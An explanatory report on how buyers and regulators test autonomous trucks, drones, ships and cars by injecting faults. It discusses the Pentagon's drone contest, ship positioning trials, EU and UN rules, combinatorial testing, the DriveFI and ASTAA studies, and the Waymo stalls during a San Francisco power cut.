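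The Pentagon kept the missions unscripted for the same reason that the port doesn't announce which camera it will cover. The drawback is that two drones may not face equally hard conditions. A jammer that starts while one drone is crossing open ground may do no harm, but the same interference could crash a drone that is entering a window. Only many repeated flights would even this out.

Rank determined the size of the order. In each mission, the planned order was 8,000 drones for first place and 1,000 fewer for each place below, down to 4,000 for fifth. At the fixed price of $4,500 for a long-range drone, first place was worth $36 million excluding munitions, fifth place $18 million and sixth place nothing. The reported orders fit this scale. Neros came first in close quarters and third at long range, which would give it 8,000 plus 6,000 drones, matching the order for 14,000 that Terrill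 reports.

### How much jamming there was

The Pentagon announced through S2MARTS that all drones had to be resilient to radio jamming and loss of satellite navigation. It said the final would include missions with radio links and satellite navigation "degraded or denied", and it called performance in such conditions "paramount".

The minimum requirements for the qualifier were milder. A close-quarters drone had to fly through a window and into the next room amid radio signals like those of a city, which are not deliberate jamming. A long-range drone had to fly 10 kilometres with a training payload, with no mention of jamming. But the vendors were also ranked on harder test lanes. The official responsible for the test design had said that performance under electronic attack would be a key difference between competitors at this stage, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*.

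The results are much less specific. The officials' summary, which Harper quotes, counts 1,858 sorties by 23 platforms from 19 companies, and the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top finishers. All 11 long-range platforms reached 15 kilometres. The summary does not say how strong the jamming was, how many flights faced it or what share of those flights hit their targets. Readers can't work this out from the ranking, because the Pentagon had announced that it would not share its scoring method. The score also covered soldiers' opinions, the origin of the parts and factory capacity.

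Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range contest, said its drones had proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions". That is some evidence that the final included jamming, but the phrase is vague and comes from a vendor advertising its win. The same official had also warned before the event that rules on radio emissions limit realistic jamming at American test ranges. The announced plan and the vendor's statement make it likely that some jamming took place, but they don't show how severe it was or whether it changed the finishing order.

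An example shows why the missing figures matter. The 1,858 sorties average about 80 per platform. Suppose each platform flew half of its sorties under jamming.

| | Hits in 40 clear flights | Hits in 40 jammed flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 36 | 10 | 46 of 80 |
| Drone B | 23 | 23 | 46 of 80 |

The two drones have the same total, but a unit facing an enemy with jammers should prefer drone B. A buyer can see this only if the testers report the two conditions separately.

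The range comparison also needs care. Officials compared the 15 kilometres that every long-range platform reached in Gauntlet II with the 24% of drones that reached 10 kilometres in Gauntlet I. The earlier figure appears to count individual drones, but a platform is a design, and one successful flight may be enough for a design to count as having reached 15 kilometres. The qualifier had also removed any long-range design that couldn't fly 10 kilometres. The drones probably still improved a great deal.

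A ranking is also limited as an acceptance test because someone always comes first, even if every drone does badly under jamming. The Pentagon had some protection because it could choose fewer than five winners per mission, but its published terms set no minimum hit rate for jammed flights. The port's clause on the blocked camera sets a fixed standard, so a truck that hits the trailer fails regardless of how competing trucks perform.

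Testers of armed drones also need to record what a drone does when it misses. If a jammed drone continues on its own, it might hit the selected vehicle, crash in a field or strike something else. The last two outcomes both count as misses in a hit rate, although striking something else could kill someone. The published criteria include strike accuracy, and the long-range missions required soldiers to identify targets correctly, but the published results don't include a count of wrong targets.

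### Does a fibre-optic cable make a drone robust?

Skycutter, a British company, won Gauntlet I with 99.3 points, ahead of Neros with 87.5. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* reports that pilots can control Skycutter's drone through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies, and the pilot's commands and the video travel along the thread as light, so radio jammers can't interfere with that link.

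Nobody jammed the drones in Gauntlet I, so the 99.3 points are not evidence of resistance to jamming. The cable may have helped in other ways, such as by giving the pilot a clear picture behind buildings where radio reception is poor.

Whether a drone's control cable counts as robustness to jamming depends on the requirement. If soldiers need a drone that can hit a target 10 kilometres away while an enemy jams the radio, a cable-controlled drone meets the requirement, and it would be unreasonable to mark it down for avoiding the jamming instead of withstanding it. Engineers often make a system safer by removing its dependence on something fragile. But a successful flight on a cable provides no evidence about the drone's radio, because the fault stays dormant when the radio isn't in use. It also provides little evidence about satellite navigation, unless the drone was navigating by satellite.

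The cable can snag on a tree, break in a sharp turn, get caught in a propeller or run out. A fair test of such a drone would therefore include cutting the cable in mid-flight to see whether the drone switches to its radio, continues on its own or falls.

The Pentagon's S2MARTS required every drone to have a wireless link, and drones with a cable had to fly the qualifier both with and without it. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the aim was to keep drones from depending on a single means of communication. A flight that starts without the cable does not test the switch from one link to the other, as a mid-flight cut would, and the published terms do not mention such a cut.

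A vendor that offers a cable has to supply it with only 10% of the drones in its order. Skycutter came fourth in the long-range contest of Gauntlet II, a place that comes with an order for 5,000 drones. If its entry used a cable, about 500 of those drones would come with one and the other 4,500 would rely on a wireless link. A commander who receives a drone without a cable needs to know how it behaves on the wireless link.

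Skycutter fell from first to fourth, but the ranking can't show whether this was because the new rules reduced the advantage of its cable. The missions, distances and competitors had also changed.

The third phase may allow more realistic tests. S2MARTS describes a longer-lasting test environment, possibly with jamming of satellite navigation, in which companies can adapt their drones within weeks. Applications closed on 13 October 2026, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, and Gauntlet III is due in spring 2027. Vendors can rarely use a real jammer on their own, so access to one should lead to better drones. It will also let them practise against the kind of equipment later used in deciding their orders, so the Pentagon will have a reason to vary the jamming in the contest itself.

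### Ships that hold position by computer

A ship that drills a well or supports divers often can't anchor, because the water is too deep or there are pipelines on the seabed. Instead, a computer holds it in place by continually adjusting the thrusters, a technique called dynamic positioning. The computer gets the ship's position from satellite receivers and other references, such as acoustic beacons on the seabed. It gets the heading from gyrocompasses and the wind from sensors on the mast.

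The system can fail in two ways. If the thrusters lose power, wind and current carry the ship away, which sailors call a drift-off. If the computer uses a false position, it may drive the ship off its station with working thrusters, which they call a drive-off. The yard truck that steers by a black image fails in a similar way, because its engine also correctly follows the computer's wrong commands.

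The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, issued guidelines for ships that hold their position automatically in 1994 and revised them in 2017. The guidelines define three equipment classes by the faults a ship should withstand without losing its position. A Class 1 ship may lose its position after a single fault. A Class 2 ship should keep it after any single fault in an active part, such as a generator, a thruster or a switchboard. A Class 3 ship should also keep it after fire or flooding destroys everything in one compartment.

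For the two higher classes, the guidelines call for a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of the ship could fail and predict what would still work afterwards. Suppose a ship has six thrusters, three on each of two switchboards. If losing a switchboard is the worst single fault, the ship should work only in weather in which the remaining three thrusters can hold it in position. The positioning computer repeats this calculation during the job and warns the crew when the wind becomes too strong for the ship to hold its position after that fault.

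Then the crew tests the analysis's prediction for each failure at sea. While the ship holds position, they stop a thruster, trip a generator, black out a switchboard, disconnect a gyrocompass or cut off a position reference, and they record whether the ship stays where it is. If blacking out the first switchboard also stops a thruster on the second, the engineers have found a connection they missed on paper. Such a connection can let a single failure disable both a system and its backup.

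Cutting off a sensor is an easier test than feeding it false data, because the computer can readily detect a silent receiver and ignore it. A receiver whose reported position slowly drifts is more dangerous, because the computer may follow it. A good trial therefore includes plausible but false signals as well as missing ones. With three position references, the computer can reject one that disagrees with the other two, but this fails if two of them are satellite receivers affected by the same disturbance.

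The IMO guidelines recommend a full test before a ship enters service, another at least every five years and a smaller survey every year. These recommendations gain force through national authorities and through classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. Societies such as DNV and the American Bureau of Shipping require the analysis and the trials before they certify a ship for one of the higher classes. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), the offshore contractors' trade body, publishes detailed guidance on both, including annual trials.

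Under the IMO guidelines, the owner and the customer agree on the class a job needs based on the risk of losing position, although some coastal states set a minimum. An oil company hiring a ship to work beside a platform will commonly ask for Class 2 or 3, read the analysis and the latest trial report, and send its own inspector. This practice is widespread but not a universal legal duty, so its strictness depends on the customer. An owner with an unresolved serious finding may have to repair the ship and repeat the test before the hire begins.

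Outsiders can't easily judge how well the trials work, because the reports usually stay with the owner, the classification society and the customers. Without the reports, they can't count the defects found or compare them with later accidents. IMCA publishes yearly analyses of incidents in which ships lost position or came close to it, but contractors report these incidents voluntarily and the analyses do not name the ships. The analyses help identify which parts fail, but they can't show whether ships with thorough trials have fewer incidents. That would require data on the hours all ships worked and the quality of each ship's trials.

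Industry guidance expects diving ships to withstand any single fault, but they can still lose position. In September 2012, the diving ship *Bibby Topaz* lost its automatic positioning in the North Sea while divers were working on the seabed. As the ship drifted, it snapped the line that supplied one of them, Chris Lemons, with breathing gas, heat and light. The documentary *Last Breath* (2019) tells how he survived for about half an hour on the seabed before a colleague recovered him. One accident can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a customer would be wrong to take "tolerates any single fault" to mean "will not lose position".

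The ship's settings during the trial also limit what the result covers. Crews can run the two switchboards separately or connect them. Connecting them may save fuel by letting the ship run fewer generators, but it also means a single electrical fault can reach both switchboards. If the crew carried out the trials with the switchboards separate and later connects them, the ship will be less safe than it was when tested.

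### How the two tests compare

| | Gauntlet II | Dynamic-positioning trials |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the faults | The Pentagon, which withheld the full scenarios | Usually specialists hired by the owner, with review by a classification society |
| Who runs the test | Government testers, with soldiers as pilots | The crew, with the specialists and often a surveyor watching |
| What outsiders can read | The ranking, the number of sorties and the ranges | Anonymous incident reports, but rarely a trial report |
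| What a failure costs | The whole order, though the vendor can enter the next phase | Repairs, a repeat test and possibly lost hire |

The owner of a ship knows beforehand which faults the crew will inject, but this matters less than it would in the port's test because the list is so long. An owner who prepares for the failure of every thruster, generator, switchboard and sensor has largely achieved the test's purpose. Secrecy matters most when the buyer can inject only a few faults, as when the Pentagon uses a jammer on a restricted range. The remaining danger on a ship is that the specialists will leave a fault off the list, since they work for the owner, who has an interest in keeping it short.

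The port could combine the two approaches. It could ask the truck's vendor for a failure analysis, with a prediction of what the truck will do when each camera, scanner, computer or radio link fails. Its tester could then pick ten entries without announcing them and compare the truck's behaviour with the predictions. If the vendor predicted that the truck would stop and it drives on, the port has reason to doubt the other entries too, because the vendor evidently doesn't understand its product as well as it thought.

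The penalties differ mainly in timing. A drone maker that finishes sixth immediately loses an order worth millions of dollars, even if it was only slightly worse than the company in fifth place. This gives it a strong reason to do well in the contest, but the contest happens once per phase. A shipowner usually faces a smaller loss, but faces it every year, which is a reason to keep the ship in the condition in which it passed. A port that plans to run its trucks for ten years has more use for this recurring pressure, and could increase it by tying part of the maintenance fee to the result of its yearly test.

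## Choosing which faults to inject

The port's sample contract includes only one fault, a covered lens. But a truck can also lose its satellite signal, get a false distance from its laser scanner, or wait for a remote operator who never answers. The port can test only a small fraction of the possible faults, so it needs a list of them and a way to choose which to test.

### Building the list

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers can work backwards from a harm by drawing a fault tree. Suppose the harm is that a truck hits a worker on foot. The truck must either fail to detect the worker in time or fail to brake. It fails to detect him only if the camera and the laser scanner both miss him. The camera may miss him because of a blocked lens or a frozen image, and the scanner because of heavy rain or a knocked mounting. The faults at the ends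 of the tree's branches are the candidates for injection.

The port can also use the tree to choose which faults to combine. Failed brakes are enough to cause the collision, but a blocked lens isn't, because the scanner may still detect the worker. The port can block only the lens to find out whether the scanner makes up for the camera. The port has to disturb both sensors to learn what the truck does when both miss the worker.

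Engineers can also work forwards from each part, as in the shipowners' failure modes and effects analysis. Another method, system-theoretic process analysis, examines the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines, because harm can occur even when no part has broken. For example, a remote operator might approve a manoeuvre while watching video that is three seconds old.

Incident records can add faults that nobody thought of when planning the tests. Hutchison and colleagues mention the European lander that crashed on Mars in 2016, probably because its software didn't allow for timing differences between its sensors. The software calculated that the lander was on the ground while it was still several kilometres up. A port that reads about this case might add a test in which a scanner's readings arrive half a second late. The port's maintenance logs can show how often lenses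 get dirty and where the radio drops out. But its records of tractors with human drivers will contain few camera faults, because those drivers didn't need cameras.

### What standards and regulations require

Standards and regulations supply more entries, though they are written mostly for manufacturers and public authorities. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles and recommends fault injection. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a working camera. It calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and test the vehicle in them. Mud on a lens is near the border between the two standards, so a vendor that uses only one could leave it out.

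UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires both fault injection and monitoring of the running system, according to *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* by Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues. The standard doesn't require developers to use the two together, but the paper argues that they should.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum voted twice on identical rules because its members belong to two agreements. Under the older agreement, from 1958, a vehicle produced in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that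 agreement and voted under the other one.

The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

The UN rules offer a buyer few ready-made fault tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass marks. One of the last amendments in June concerned how the manufacturer describes the vehicle's response to failures, such as switching to a spare system or giving up some functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists it with a clarification about confirmatory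 track tests. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in April the engineering society SAE proposed letting assessors name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence. A port could include the same right in its contract.

The EU's rules are more specific about faults. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and manufacturers of vehicles built mainly for ports may apply for it voluntarily. Testers must check how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any individual unit by applying the signals that a broken unit would produce. They must also test critical situations, which can include a lost connection or an absent remote operator. The results must match the manufacturer's hazard analysis, which may use any of the three methods described above.

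An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 comes closest to the port's own test. It applies to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), testers do the following while the car is driving:

- cover the sensors that watch the car's actual path
- interrupt the wireless signal between the car and the car park
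- cut the data connection of a sensor that matters on that path
- induce a critical fault in the car park's equipment
- disable a system in the car that the parking function needs

The words "actual path" rule out covering a camera that the car isn't using. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its operating conditions, but the approval authority can add others and sets the pass criteria.

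China is preparing a mandatory national standard based on the UN rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says the standard will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and for Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating conditions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), from China.org.cn's German edition, reports that by 26 June the standard had been drafted and was awaiting approval. Neither announcement specifies which faults testers will have to inject, though the German one mentions standardised test scenarios.

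### Writing down one fault

The EU's parking tests don't specify how much of a sensor to cover or for how long. A port that wants to repeat a test, or compare two trucks, has to decide such details itself.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Part | Left front camera |
| Type | Black image |
| Severity | The whole lens |
| Onset | 40 metres before a parked trailer |
| Duration | 2 seconds |
| Road situation | Loaded truck at 15 km/h, dry ground, daylight |

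Every element can change the result. In this example, the camera recovers after about 8 metres, when the trailer is about 32 metres away. If the tester instead covers the lens 5 metres before the trailer, the truck reaches the trailer in about 1.2 seconds, before the camera recovers.

The number of possible tests grows quickly. Suppose the port considers 8 cameras, 5 types of fault, 4 severities, 5 onsets, 5 durations and 12 road situations:

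8 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 12 = 48,000

Running each combination once, at ten minutes a run, would take 8,000 hours, or 1,000 eight-hour working days. These combinations also leave out faults in scanners, radio links and brakes. Allowing two cameras to fail at the same time, each with its own fault type and severity, adds another 3.36 million combinations.

### Random draws and covering every pair

The simplest way to choose is to draw runs at random. If the port draws them in proportion to how often each fault and situation occurs in its yard, the share of runs the truck fails estimates how often it will fail in service when a fault occurs. But most of the runs will be easy, because most faults occur when the truck has plenty of room.

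Combinatorial testing spreads a small number of runs more evenly. The tester makes sure that every pair of values, or every triple, occurs together at least once. In this example, the tester always disturbs the camera that faces the trailer and varies four other things, each with three values. Trying everything would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 runs, but nine are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | Image | Duration | Light | Load |
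|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 1 s | Daylight | Empty |
| 2 | Black | 10 s | Low sun | Half |
| 3 | Black | 30 s | Floodlights | Full |
| 4 | Blurred | 1 s | Low sun | Full |
| 5 | Blurred | 10 s | Floodlights | Empty |
| 6 | Blurred | 30 s | Daylight | Half |
| 7 | Frozen | 1 s | Floodlights | Half |
| 8 | Frozen | 10 s | Daylight | Full |
| 9 | Frozen | 30 s | Low sun | Empty |

If the truck fails whenever the image freezes under a full load, run 8 will expose the defect. But the nine runs will miss a defect that appears only when the image freezes for 30 seconds under a full load. Covering every triple takes 27 runs. For the port's list of 48,000 combinations, covering every pair would take at least 96 runs, or two working days, and covering every triple at least 480, or ten days.

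The method works well only if most failures depend on a few factors. The American standards institute NIST reports on its page *Autonomous Systems* that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors. It gives the example of a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which required four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Testing every pair of factors could easily have missed this combination. NIST also cites an experiment by Klück and colleagues (2023) in which testing every combination of three factors exposed all the types of fault in driving software, while random and search-based testing did not always do so.

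The port still has to choose the factors. If nobody thinks of wet ground, a table that covers every triple of the other factors won't include it.

### DriveFI and guided search

In guided search, a program predicts which runs are likely to end badly and tries those. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration. Its researchers, from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA, used a tool called DriveFI to test NVIDIA's driving software and Baidu's open-source Apollo system in simulators.

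For Apollo, the study considered 41 types of fault, such as a brake command forced to its maximum or a pedestrian deleted from the list of detected objects. Each could occur at any of 2,400 moments in a drive, which makes 98,400 possible faults per drive. At nine minutes per simulation, running them all would have taken 615 days.

DriveFI looks for moments when the car is safe but has little room to spare. It compares two distances. The first, *d*<sub>safe</sub>, is how far the car can travel before it would hit something, and the other, *d*<sub>stop</sub>, is how far it needs to stop. The difference is the safety margin:

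δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

A fault is critical if the margin δ is above zero without the fault and zero or less with it. In one example, a car is driving at about 120 km/h when another car moves into its lane, shrinking δ from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the first car's throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, it can no longer stop in time. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have done no harm.

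The search has four steps:

1. The simulator runs each drive without a fault and records the car's speed, position, detected objects and commands at every moment.
2. The researchers train a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those it influences and probabilities describe how strongly. They take the arrows from the design of the driving software and the probabilities from simulated runs with and without faults.
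3. For every moment and every type of fault, the program sets the affected variable to its faulty value, predicts the car's most likely motion at the next moment and recalculates δ.
4. The simulator runs only the faults for which the predicted margin has disappeared.

Setting a variable is different from observing it. A high throttle is normally evidence that the road is clear, because the software accelerates on clear roads, but a throttle forced up by a fault is not. DriveFI therefore removes the arrows that lead into the faulty variable and keeps those that lead out of it, so the prediction includes the effects of the throttle without the false conclusion that the road is clear.

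The search took less than four hours and found 561 faults across three drives. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460, or 82%, produced a hazard. Nearly all the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. The 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments, such as when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car started to brake. On one drive the search found nothing, because no other vehicle was in the car's lane.

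By contrast, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. The software recalculates its commands several times a second, so a single wrong value soon disappears. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands.

Guided search is much more efficient than random injection, but this contrast somewhat exaggerates the difference. The random experiments seem to have included many faults of a different kind, such as flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran NVIDIA's software. Drawing 5,000 faults at random from the same list for the same three drives would be expected to find about eight of the 460 hazards, or one in about 640 runs. Guided search found a hazard in about four of every five runs.

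About 7% of the flipped bits made the software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues did not count these as hazards because they expected a backup system to take over. A port should not assume that a backup will take over in its truck, and can test this by shutting down the main computer while the truck is moving.

The port probably couldn't run DriveFI itself, because the tool needs changes to the driving software's source code and the researchers had NVIDIA's help. But the port could ask the vendor to run a similar search in its own simulator, hand over the moments with the smallest margins, and let the port's tester recreate a few of them with a foam trailer.

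DriveFI searched a few fixed drives in which the car never changed lanes. Newer methods also search for dangerous traffic situations. By 2025, researchers were using language models to write such situations, and diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to produce the movements of other road users. These programs can add a car that brakes suddenly to an otherwise empty lane, but they may also generate a situation that no driver could survive. A vendor could fairly reject a failure in such a run, so the port should first check that the truck avoids the collision when there is no fault.

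### Sending values that make no sense

DriveFI only doubled or halved the speeds and positions it changed, because the software might have recognised a more extreme value as an error. Hutchison and colleagues did the opposite with their tool ASTAA, sending robots values that no working component should produce. Many of the robots did not recognise these values as errors.

The tool chooses from a dictionary of awkward values for each type of data. These include infinity, empty objects, numbers far outside the normal range, and NaN ("not a number"), which a computer stores as the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. Because the tool changes only one field of a message, the robot runs normally until it uses the bad value.

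The defects were often simple:

- **A speed of NaN.** One robot checked whether its speed was above the limit. Any such comparison with NaN comes out false, so the robot never registered that it was too fast and kept accelerating.
- **Reversing.** A vehicle treated its speed in reverse as a negative number, which is always below the limit.
- **A huge angle.** One program reduced large angles by subtracting a full turn again and again. With a large enough number, each subtraction disappeared in rounding and the program never finished.
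- **An impossible arm position.** A bad value could drive a robot's arm into its own base. The developers dismissed the report as implausible, then triggered the defect by accident a few weeks later and wrecked an expensive tool on the end of the arm.

The last case is a warning against deleting faults from the list because they look far-fetched.

These tests find many defects with little effort. Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 defects from 11 projects and found that 42% could be triggered by a bad value in a single field. This fits NIST's finding that failures depend on few factors, but many of the defects also needed 10 to 14 other fields to have particular values. The running robot supplied those values, whereas a tester writing messages from scratch would rarely have chosen them. A port should therefore inject bad values into a working truck rather than one parked with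 its engine on.

Testers also need to know what counts as a failure. In one system that came with written safety requirements, 64% of the defects broke those requirements without making the software crash or hang. Zizyte and colleagues later found a similar pattern in an unmanned ground vehicle's software, where 22 of 27 defects showed up only when they checked safety rules. They also found that a careless rule can miss a violation. ArduPilot, an open-source drone system, kept its speed within the limit in each direction but not overall. With a limit of 5 metres a second, for example, a drone flying at 4 metres a second forwards and 4 sideways has an overall speed of about 5.7.

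Most of the systems in the 2018 study were prototypes, so a finished truck may do better. But the later study covered more mature systems, including robots already on sale, and every one broke at least one safety rule. In *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre (NREC), which built the tool, recommends it for acceptance testing and notes that it needs no source code. The port would still need the vendor's descriptions of the messages.

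### Bringing in a red team

The methods so far can only test faults that someone has listed or built into the simulator. A red team can add others. The port could give a crane driver, a dispatcher and a robotics engineer a truck for a day and ask them to make it fail. The crane driver might know that polished tank containers reflect the floodlights. The engineer might replay an old position message or place a false lane marking on the ground.

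The port and the vendor should agree on limits beforehand. The port would learn little about the truck's software if the team dropped a container on it. Reasonable limits might be the promised operating conditions plus whatever an intruder could carry through the gate. The result also depends heavily on who is on the team, so the port should be careful when comparing two vendors whose trucks were tested by different people.

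### Why a search gives no failure rate

A search selects runs that look dangerous, so a vendor could rightly object if a buyer took its truck's 82% failure rate in those runs as the rate across all faults. DriveFI's 561 critical faults are 0.19% of the 295,200 on the full list, but that isn't a failure rate either, because it treats every fault as equally likely. Mud covers lenses far more often than a computer error erases a pedestrian the system has detected.

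Counting weaknesses doesn't work well for comparing products. If a search finds 40 dangerous faults in one truck and 10 in another, the second truck may be safer, or the search program may have modelled it badly and missed most of its faults. DriveFI raised 101 false alarms, but nobody knows how many dangerous faults it missed, because finding out would have required the simulations that the search was meant to avoid.

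A port therefore needs two sets of runs and should report them separately. It can base the pass mark on runs under conditions sampled at random from its yard, and use guided search and a red team to look for individual dangers. The contract should specify what happens if the search or the red team finds one. For example, the vendor might have to repair any fault that leads to contact with a person, however rare, but only explain one that makes the truck stop unnecessarily.

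### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

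Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car occasionally requests confirmation before it goes. With so many signals out at once, these requests surged and created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and called the cars back to their depots in waves.

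A list of faults for a single vehicle would probably have included a dark traffic light, and the car would probably have passed. It would have stopped, perhaps asked for confirmation, got an answer quickly and driven on. But when many cars do the same thing at once, their requests can exceed what the operators can handle. Suppose a team of operators can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute there is hardly any wait. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer.

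Smaller power cuts had not exposed the problem either. Waymo says its confirmation procedure worked well in those, and that it dated from the service's early days, when there were fewer cars. The company has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Its account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't judge how much of the street blockage was due to the backlog alone.

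A hazard analysis might have found this in advance, depending on the harm it started from. The EU's rules require manufacturers to consider lost connections and problems with remote operators and outside infrastructure, but a tester could satisfy this by leaving one car without an operator and watching it stop safely. Someone who started from a different harm, such as a fire engine stuck behind stopped taxis, would have had a better chance. They could then ask what might stop many cars at the same time, and a power cut is one of the more obvious answers.

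At the port, a power cut could knock out the floodlights and the wireless network for all 30 trucks at once. Under the sample contract the vendor brings only one truck, so the port would have to ask for several, or send the control room simulated requests from the missing ones. The port could then switch off the network in one block while five trucks are working in it and a single operator is on duty. It would measure how long each truck waits and check whether a fire engine can still get past.

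## Simulators, test benches and live trials as places to inject faults

The port has a list of faults and must now decide where to inject them. It could use a simulator, a hardware-in-the-loop bench with the truck's real computer, a closed track or the working terminal. To compare the four, suppose that in each one the truck's laser scanner (lidar) delivers its measurements 200 milliseconds late.

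At 15 km/h, the truck travels about 0.8 metres in that time. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

*d*<sub>stop</sub> = *v*² / 2*a*<sub>max</sub> + *vL*

where *v* is the speed, *a*<sub>max</sub> the hardest possible braking and *L* the delay between sensing and acting. If a loaded truck can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 4.3 metres to stop from 15 km/h, and the late lidar adds 0.8. From 30 km/h it needs 17.4 metres, and the lidar adds 1.7. This looks harmless for a truck that keeps a few metres in reserve. But the formula assumes that the truck recognises the obstacle and brakes properly, and late data can interfere with both.

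### Specifying the delay

A fault described only as "200 milliseconds late" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the lidar lags or freezes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes a toolkit for injecting sensor faults, distinguishes the two. A lidar makes 10 to 20 scans a second, so with a 200-millisecond lag the truck would be working with data two to four scans old. The scene would keep moving, but a worker crossing the lane would appear where he was a moment ago. In a freeze, the lidar keeps repeating its last good scan, so the scene stands still.

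The tester also has to decide what happens to the time stamp on each scan. Driving software uses these stamps to pair a scan with a camera image from the same moment. If a late scan has the correct stamp, the software can pair it with an older image or reject it, but if the stamp is wrong, the software combines the old scan with a new image.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports that delaying lidar data by a single scan cut a standard accuracy score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%. The score counts a car as found only if its predicted position overlaps the real one closely enough, so some of the cars counted as missed may have been detected in slightly the wrong place. But when the researchers fed mistimed data to a complete driving system in simulation, the results included collisions and phantom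 braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

The port should therefore test the lag with both honest and wrong time stamps. It can do so in any of the four settings, which differ as follows:

| Setting | Real | Imitated | Can testers repeat a run exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The driving software, or a model of it | The truck, yard, sensors and onboard computer | Yes, if they control every random choice |
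| Bench | The software and the truck's own computer | The truck, yard and sensor signals | Almost, but timing inside the computer varies |
| Closed track | The whole truck, the ground and the weather | Other traffic, people and the lag | Only roughly |
| Live operation | Everything except the lag | The lag | No |

### Simulation

In a pure simulation, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer while another program calculates the yard, the truck's movement and the lidar's measurements. The tester injects the lag by holding each scan in a queue for 200 milliseconds. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) did this in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, with a simulated miniature racing car that had to overtake another. They also added noise, dropped some scans and varied the number of false short distances, so their results don't isolate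 the effect of the lag.

Their car had a watchdog, a small safety program that stops the vehicle when its input is too old. A watchdog that measures the time since the last scan arrived does not detect a lag, because outdated scans still arrive every 100 milliseconds. One that compares the scan's time stamp with the clock does detect it, but only if the time stamp is correct.

Simulation can't hurt anyone, and it is fast and cheap once someone has built the model of the yard. *ASAM's Fault Injection Testing MIL*, a guide from a standards association for vehicle testing, gives a rate of hundreds of faults per minute for simple software models, with perfectly reproducible results. A full simulation with camera images is much slower. The main risk is a wrong result, because the simulator has no real sensor to break and the tester has to guess what a broken one would send. In ASAM's example,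 the engineer works out from the electronics that a failed distance sensor in a cruise control would probably send either zero or "not a number", and tests whether either value makes the car brake hard. If the real sensor fails by sending a plausible but wrong distance, this test misses the fault.

Simulations of delay also give very different results for different vehicles. Weng and Yun delayed the commands of a driving system that used a single camera. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, every version completed at least 11 of its 12 runs. At 200 milliseconds, each version completed at most one run and collided in at least 10. In *SWIFT* (2026), which reports 660 runs at each delay, another camera-based system completed 372 without any delay, 344 at 100 milliseconds, 110 at 500 and 6 at 1,000. But in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*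 (2026), a simulated miniature vehicle never left its route, even with camera images 300 milliseconds old.

A fixed track is easier than city traffic, which probably explains part of the difference. In both studies with steep declines, the software also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the delay alone may have caused only part of the decline. None of the three studies delayed one sensor while keeping another on time. The port can't use any of them to decide whether 200 milliseconds is acceptable for its truck.

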